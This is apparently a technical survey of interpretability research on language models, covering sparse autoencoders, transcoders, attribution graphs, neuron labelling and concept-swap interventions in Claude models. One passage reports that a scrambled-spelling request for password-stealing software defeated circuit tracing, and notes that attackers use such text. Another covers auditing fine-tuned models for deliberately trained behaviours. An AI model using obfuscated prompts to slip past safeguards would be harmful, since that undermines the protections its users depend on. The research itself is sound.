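The company Goodfire published autoencoders for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. It later released two for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* as the first public autoencoders for a model of that size. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. The Qwen team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope*, with autoencoders for seven models, in May 2026.

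| Open set | Largest model | What it contains for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama | 70 billion parameters | Sparse autoencoder |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two autoencoders, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 27 billion | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer |
| Qwen-Scope | 35 billion | Autoencoders for every layer |

Coverage of layers falls as models get larger. Goodfire reports gathering 3 billion activations overnight from the very large open model Kimi K2 Thinking, so collecting the data is no longer the main obstacle. But even a set of features for every layer does not show how one feature leads to another.

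### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

To find those connections, researchers have to get past the nonlinear functions in the MLP blocks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way round this in 2024 with transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input using sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

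ŷ_ℓ = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here a_k holds the strengths of the features that read from layer k, D(k→ℓ) converts them into contributions at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output there. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on feature activity.

Cross-layer transcoders can give shorter explanations. If a model strengthens the same concept at seven layers in a row, ordinary transcoders need a chain of seven features, while a cross-layer transcoder may need only one. But the number of matrices rises steeply with depth, because each layer needs a separate matrix D for itself and every later layer. A model with 10 layers needs 55 of them, and one with 60 layers needs 1,830. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

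An attribution graph uses these features to explain why a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record where each attention head attends, along with the scaling factors of the normalization steps.
2. They replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's prediction and add an error term equal to whatever the prediction missed. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
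3. They treat the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors as constants. With these frozen, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
4. They calculate each contribution and draw it as an edge.
5. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
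6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from s up to the layer before t

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature, d_s(ℓ) is what that feature writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target feature reads. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a signal from the source feature to the target feature.

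Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and error terms contribute 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.0, and the feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. An eighth of the input comes from error terms, and the graph does not show what produced them because they have no incoming edges.

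### The Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The graph contained the route through "Texas" that Amodei describes and a second route from "capital" to "Austin" through a "say a capital" group. The researchers concluded that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step but also used a shortcut.

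The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They first inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

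The researchers then took the "California" features from a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated. Swapping in places that are not US states could also work, but some of these swaps needed stronger interventions, perhaps because those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

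Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the researchers held the activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that any effects on features before that layer would agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the same procedure, typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the experiments confirm the direction of an effect more than its size.

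### How well the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer research model with the transcoder's predictions, leaving out the error terms. They tested this replacement only on prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent. With 10 million features, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of these prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to guess. The transcoder's reconstruction error for this model was about 11.5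 per cent, with 88 features active per token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 per cent, with 235 features active.

To check whether the mechanisms matched too, the researchers compared the predicted and measured effects of interventions. Ablating a feature changed other features by amounts that had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. The researchers then made the same edits in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The discrepancies grew over the following layers, and the predicted sizes of the changes became very inaccurate. Larger transcoders reproduce activations more accurately, but their predictions were worse on size and possibly slightly worse on direction.

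*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies one way a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's. In a small logical model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this change because a shorter route needs fewer active features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If the bias is common, the "Texas" step becomes more credible, since the method tends to remove such steps, but the shortcut from Dallas to Austin becomes less certain, since the transcoder might have introduced it.

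Freezing the attention patterns leaves a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which an induction head would explain. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer.

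The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, usually by comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown person.

Error terms can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limit for safety work because attackers often use this kind of unusual text.

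### Features that split, die or change

Other problems come from the features themselves. A larger autoencoder often divides one broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became narrower as the transcoder grew.

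In a related failure called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for US cities, for example, might not activate for New York or Los Angeles. Suppressing that feature to stop a model from discussing US cities would probably not stop it from discussing those two. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that information can be present even when the feature for it is inactive.

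Matryoshka autoencoders, an intended fix from 2025, train groups of features nested like Russian dolls. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and so does each larger group, which includes the smaller ones. The smallest group has little room for narrow concepts, so it should learn broad ones. Other researchers build in explicit links between general and specific features. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 but still list as an open question whether it resolves splitting.

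Dead features have proved easier to fix. The Qwen team added a second loss term to reduce them, and *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost all its autoencoders ended with a negligible share of dead features. But its largest autoencoders have about 130,000 features, compared with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, so this does not show that the fix would work at that size.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different features if their random seeds differ. Barez and colleagues list this instability, along with duplicate features, among the main failures of autoencoders. It is another case of several explanations fitting the same data, since any sparse set of features that reconstructs the activations well has a low loss. Researchers can train with several seeds and keep the features that recur, and Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some settings to allow this comparison.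 Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a recurring feature may still have the wrong label.

Experiments on artificial data show that the number of features an autoencoder recovers depends heavily on its settings. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers generated data from 128 known features, then checked how many an autoencoder found. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. A newer method, Group Bias Adaptation, recovered all of them when its assumptions about how often features occur covered the true frequencies, and 3.9 per cent when they did not. For a language model, nobody knows the true features or their frequencies, so researchers cannot check whether they have chosen good settings.

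### What share of the computation

The published percentages measure different things, so they do not combine into one figure for coverage. The 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet is a share of the variance at one layer. The 50 per cent for the 18-layer model is a share of predictions on selected prompts, and the quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku is the share of prompts for which the researchers found the results satisfying.

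How much of even a single graph is explained depends on the measure, and Ameisen and colleagues use two. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. One example graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. A graph for the same prompt, built with separate transcoders for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

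Pruning a graph to make it easier to read also lowers its completeness score. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default), and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies are smaller still, and the researchers did not score them because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. All these scores take the attention patterns as given, so failing to explain how the model computes them does not lower the score.

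A feature can also count towards coverage when researchers have misunderstood it. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several from text examples alone. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects like refusal, where no complete check exists.

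The open tools for tracing computation also cover much smaller models than the open feature sets do. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, the public Circuit Tracer library began with models of 1 and 2 billion parameters and now supports one with 4 billion. Open feature sets exist for models more than 100 times as large. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method also works with neurons in place of learned features, although neurons scored lower in their comparisons.

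Coverage is easier to define for a single behaviour, where it is the share of cases in which researchers find the proposed mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it. They found features for the planned word in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have failed to learn the features it used to plan.

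## Measurements at scale: the model's own neurons

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they assume that a model's own neurons are too mixed to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption rests on a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence, and he works at Goodfire, which had itself published sparse autoencoders.

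The dispute that followed conflated the claims that researchers can label neurons, trace circuits and explain complex behaviour. Labelling a neuron means briefly describing what it responds to or contributes. Tracing a circuit means finding the neurons behind a particular prediction and showing by experiment that the prediction depends on them. Explaining a complex behaviour, such as refusing a request, means saying how the many circuits involved work together in all the situations where the behaviour occurs. By the end of November 2026 there was good evidence for labelling, some evidence for tracing in short, regular cases, and little evidence for explaining complex behaviour.

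### Neuron poles

Cammarata counts neuron "poles" instead of neurons. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, both calculated from the MLP block's input x:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is large and negative, so g works as a gate. With g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is about 11.8. With g = 4 and u = −3, it is about −11.8, so the neuron adds the same amount in the opposite direction. With g = −4 and u = 3 or −3, the activation is about 0.2 in size.

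A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that strong positive activations come from inputs that resemble w_gate + w_up, and strong negative ones from inputs that resemble w_gate − w_up. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the poles can respond to unrelated things. Someone who treats both poles together may therefore conclude that the neuron has two meanings, whereas Cammarata assigns one meaning to each pole.

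### Cammarata's case

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Results from 2023 were far worse. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The median neuron in a one-layer model at Anthropic scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. These projects used different models, tools and definitions, so the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent does not measure how much neurons have changed.

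When a neuron detects several things, Cammarata usually attributes it to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, the combination would be arbitrary, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from it.

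Cammarata reports that his account held up in every case where he watched neurons develop during training. The account is hard to test without that training history. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call them unrelated, but anyone looking for a connection can find one between almost any two concepts.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image models. InceptionV1, studied in the early "Circuits" work, had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. The network's last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

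He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, with one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but they did not combine unrelated concepts. This counts against the idea that a network starts mixing concepts whenever it runs short of neurons. But an image classifier has much less to represent than a language model, so claims about language models need separate evidence.

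The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how weak an activation researchers count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The figure also depends on the tools, one of which listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it analysed only the preceding words, although the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata does not think a single score is important, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

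Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, also found that interpretability depends on activation strength. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse across the full range of activations. The 90 per cent figure is therefore best read as applying to strongly active neurons, and its importance depends on how much the model relies on weaker activations.

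### Testing the labels

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2.0, that increase would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6 per cent on a typical token. The average loss could still hide greater damage on a few difficult tokens. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its activations.

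The researchers then traced which earlier components activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

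- A model that read a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom mentions Colorado. Passages about neighbouring states would be harder.
- The researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, token by token. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
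- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 73 per cent result is the most convincing because it measures what the label misses by how much worse the model's own predictions become, but it applies only to strong activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same each time, although a list of the texts that activate it looks mixed. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This leaves open how often a neuron contributes different concepts in different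 texts.

### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, showed the same pattern:

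| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also questioned the figure for Goodfire's own test model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but had left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent.

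Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire used.

The title *LLMs are not already clean* goes further than these results. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had one clear function, and the group's direct test of the 90 per cent claim is still to come. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to understand a model by reading labels, because reading 286,000 of them at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. A particular prediction may depend on far fewer neurons, which researchers can look for with circuit methods.

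### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons are already meaningful units, a transcoder should learn some features that match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features whose read and write directions both nearly matched those of a single neuron, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features made up around half of all feature activations in the late layers. In the Gemma 3 transcoders, the late-layer share was 57.9 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model and 82.8 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. In early layers the share was often near zero.

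The features that matched a neuron were also the most reproducible across random seeds. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes with different seeds. At the largest size, about 1 million features, around 10,500 of the 11,500 features that matched a neuron recurred with another seed. Only about 1 per cent of the other features recurred, but that is still some 11,500 features, about as many as the recurring ones that matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski's statement that only neuron features are stable therefore seems too strong for large transcoders.

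Learned features still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that was active on the right phrase for 75.6 per cent of them, against close to 0 per cent for neurons. Replacing an MLP block with only its strongest neurons also worked badly at first. It preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did only after the researchers trained a small linear correction, and it still reproduced the activations less accurately.

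### Groups of neurons behind a prediction

In January 2026, months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace circuits without a learned dictionary. For subject-verb agreement, their neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. They also found groups of neurons that carry intermediate steps in multi-step questions. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition and that the model reuses for questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups with different periods, which recalls the circles in the small network that learned modular addition.

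All these researchers chose their tasks beforehand. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, another study from Goodfire, instead searched for groups of neurons, or "communities", that Llama 3.1 8B uses together on many different prompts. The method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, score every neuron by |h · ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This estimates how much log p would change without the neuron. Keep the top five in each layer.
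2. Connect pairs of neurons that appear in these lists together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons.
4. On ten million new prompts, test whether removing a community changes the prediction, and whether keeping it preserves the prediction when the other MLP neurons in the same layers are set to zero.

In the fourth step, a few neurons that appear in the top-five lists for more than 20 per cent of prompts stay switched on. The step also requires that removing the community's layers together changes the prediction. Otherwise, any group of neurons in an unimportant layer would count as sufficient.

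One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", such as "Diagnostic services play an", which the model continues with "essential". They measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the probability of a predicted word fell from 100 per cent to 0.7 per cent, the divergence would be about 5, while a fall to 95 per cent would give about 0.05.

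| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

After the first intervention, the model continued the example with "crucial". Removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions, but that comparison matches only the number of neurons and not the size of the edit, since a random neuron is usually only weakly active. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed the tests, 99.7 per cent ended in "an", which is better evidence that the community is specific.

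No single member of the community was necessary. One neuron in layer 14 produced most of the community's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full community made almost no difference because the others compensated. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Someone who wants to control a behaviour through its neurons would therefore have to find the whole community and test combinations of its members, not just disable the neuron with the clearest label.

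Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7 per cent, and at least twelve of the model's 32 layers on 3.3 per cent. A random baseline reached 3 per cent at the one-layer threshold, so about 7 points of the 10.3 are above chance. "Explained" also has a limited meaning here, because the remaining layers and all the attention heads keep running, and the study tests neurons only at the last position of the prompt.

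The true percentages could be higher, because the search can miss communities. But most of what it found was simple. A language model sorted one set of communities by function. Of the prompts this set explained, communities for common phrases accounted for 31.3 per cent, those for suppressing particular words for 19.6 per cent, and those for formatting for 19.4 per cent. Communities for retrieval and computation, the class closest to reasoning, accounted for 2.9 per cent.

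### From labelled neurons to explained behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew an enthusiastic response online, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. But Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

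Potts was commenting in October, before Goodfire published its technical results, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. "Hunch" is no longer a fair word for the labelling. The objection that the problems are no easier has held up better, since nobody has yet used labelled neurons to explain a complex behaviour from beginning to end. Nanda's verdict also fits the record, because Arora and colleagues had already made the case for circuits built from neurons.

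Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and the 90 per cent figure can both be right, because each depends on what counts as understanding. Someone may be able to identify most of a model's parts without knowing how the model works. The center sets a strict standard, as its verdict on its own 432-parameter network showed.

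In reply to such criticism, Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He also said it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest that they matter a lot, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

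Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the compression that superposition describes happens in the residual stream and not in MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers can label the neurons directly but still have to untangle the signals that pass between them, including those that attention heads move from one position to another.

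Work on neurons has come closest to complex behaviour in auditing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned open models with those of the original versions, and found that this helped an auditor discover deliberately trained behaviours. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, but considers it reasonable to think that some will. The reply also notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in new situations. A label based on ordinary text may be a poor guide to what a neuron does in those situations.

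## Intervention experiments inside production models

To find out what a model does with a labelled unit, researchers have to change the unit and watch the output. In 2026 Anthropic published three studies that did this inside its commercial Claude models.

### A direction for every word

In the longest of the three papers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activations that a model could put into words, even when it was not about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the model's vocabulary.

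Suppose somebody adds a small vector ε to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. For a small ε, the shift is approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · ε

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of each number in the final vector with respect to each number in h. It differs between prompts, because it reflects both the words that an activation generally makes more likely and the use the model is making of it in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

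J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

A transformer ends by rescaling its final vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The lens does the same after applying J_ℓ:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The row of W_U · J_ℓ for "spider" is the "spider" direction at that layer.

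These directions come with labels and don't require training a second network. The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ, and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. It works well only in later layers. The tuned lens, also older, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It was the best of the three at predicting the next token, but it tended to skip intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of Mars, it showed "red" at layers where the Jacobian lens still showed "Mars". On multi-step questions, ablating a direction from the Jacobian lens changed the output about twice as much as ablating one from either older lens, so the best predictor was not the best means of control, as in Galeone and colleagues' experiments.

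A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough combination of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be formed by combining only a few directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space component of activations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. It had readable content only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model.

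The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and readers can judge the experiments without the comparison to brains.

### Swapping one concept for another

To exchange "spider" for "ant", let v_s and v_t be the two directions and V the matrix with these two columns. The swap is

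c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It finds the amounts of the two directions that together best reproduce h, and σ exchanges those amounts. In three dimensions, take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (4.6, 0.8, 7):

1. The activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", because 4 · (1, 0, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.6, 0.8, 0).
2. After the exchange it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant", which add up to (3.4, 3.2, 0).
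3. The part at right angles to both directions, (0, 0, 7), stays the same, so h′ = (3.4, 3.2, 7).

An ordinary projection onto the "ant" direction would have given 3.4 units at the start instead of 1, because the two directions overlap.

When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" to "ant" at every token position, the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top prediction became the answer implied by the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

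Distributed alignment search looks for whichever direction makes a swap succeed, but here the researchers had fixed the directions beforehand, using unrelated text. Each swap also implied one particular answer. The 70 per cent success rate is therefore strong evidence, because a lucky search cannot explain it and random damage would rarely change the answer from 8 to 6.

The "ant" direction might still contain a little of the answer, "6". If so, swapping the animals would work at the same layers as swapping the answers directly, but the animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier. An arithmetic example is more convincing. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the top prediction became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending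 on which step it replaced, so the later steps must have operated on it. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space.

In another experiment, the same swap had to work for several questions about the same thing. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 101 of 192 swaps succeeded at double strength and 76 did at normal strength. The normal-strength results ranged from 42 of 48 swaps for countries to none of 48 for number words.

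Researchers can partly predict these failures by measuring how strongly the original concept's direction is present in the unedited run. Swaps worked best where it was strong, and it was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. This measurement doesn't explain why swaps of number words fail. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens.

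### Whether the model ordinarily uses these directions

The lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model produces, so changing them unsurprisingly changes which word the model names. Gurnee and colleagues needed to show that these directions matter more than other representations of the same concept. They derived a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into a J-space part, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder.

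The model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped in a different item, with all edits rescaled to the same size:

| What the researchers swapped | Replacement among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% |
| The rest of the concept's direction | 5% |

Holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values reduced the 5 per cent to zero, so even that small effect had passed through the J-space. On 90 questions with an intermediate step, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent with the coordinates held fixed. This second test matters more for claims about reasoning, because the swapped word is not the one the model then outputs.

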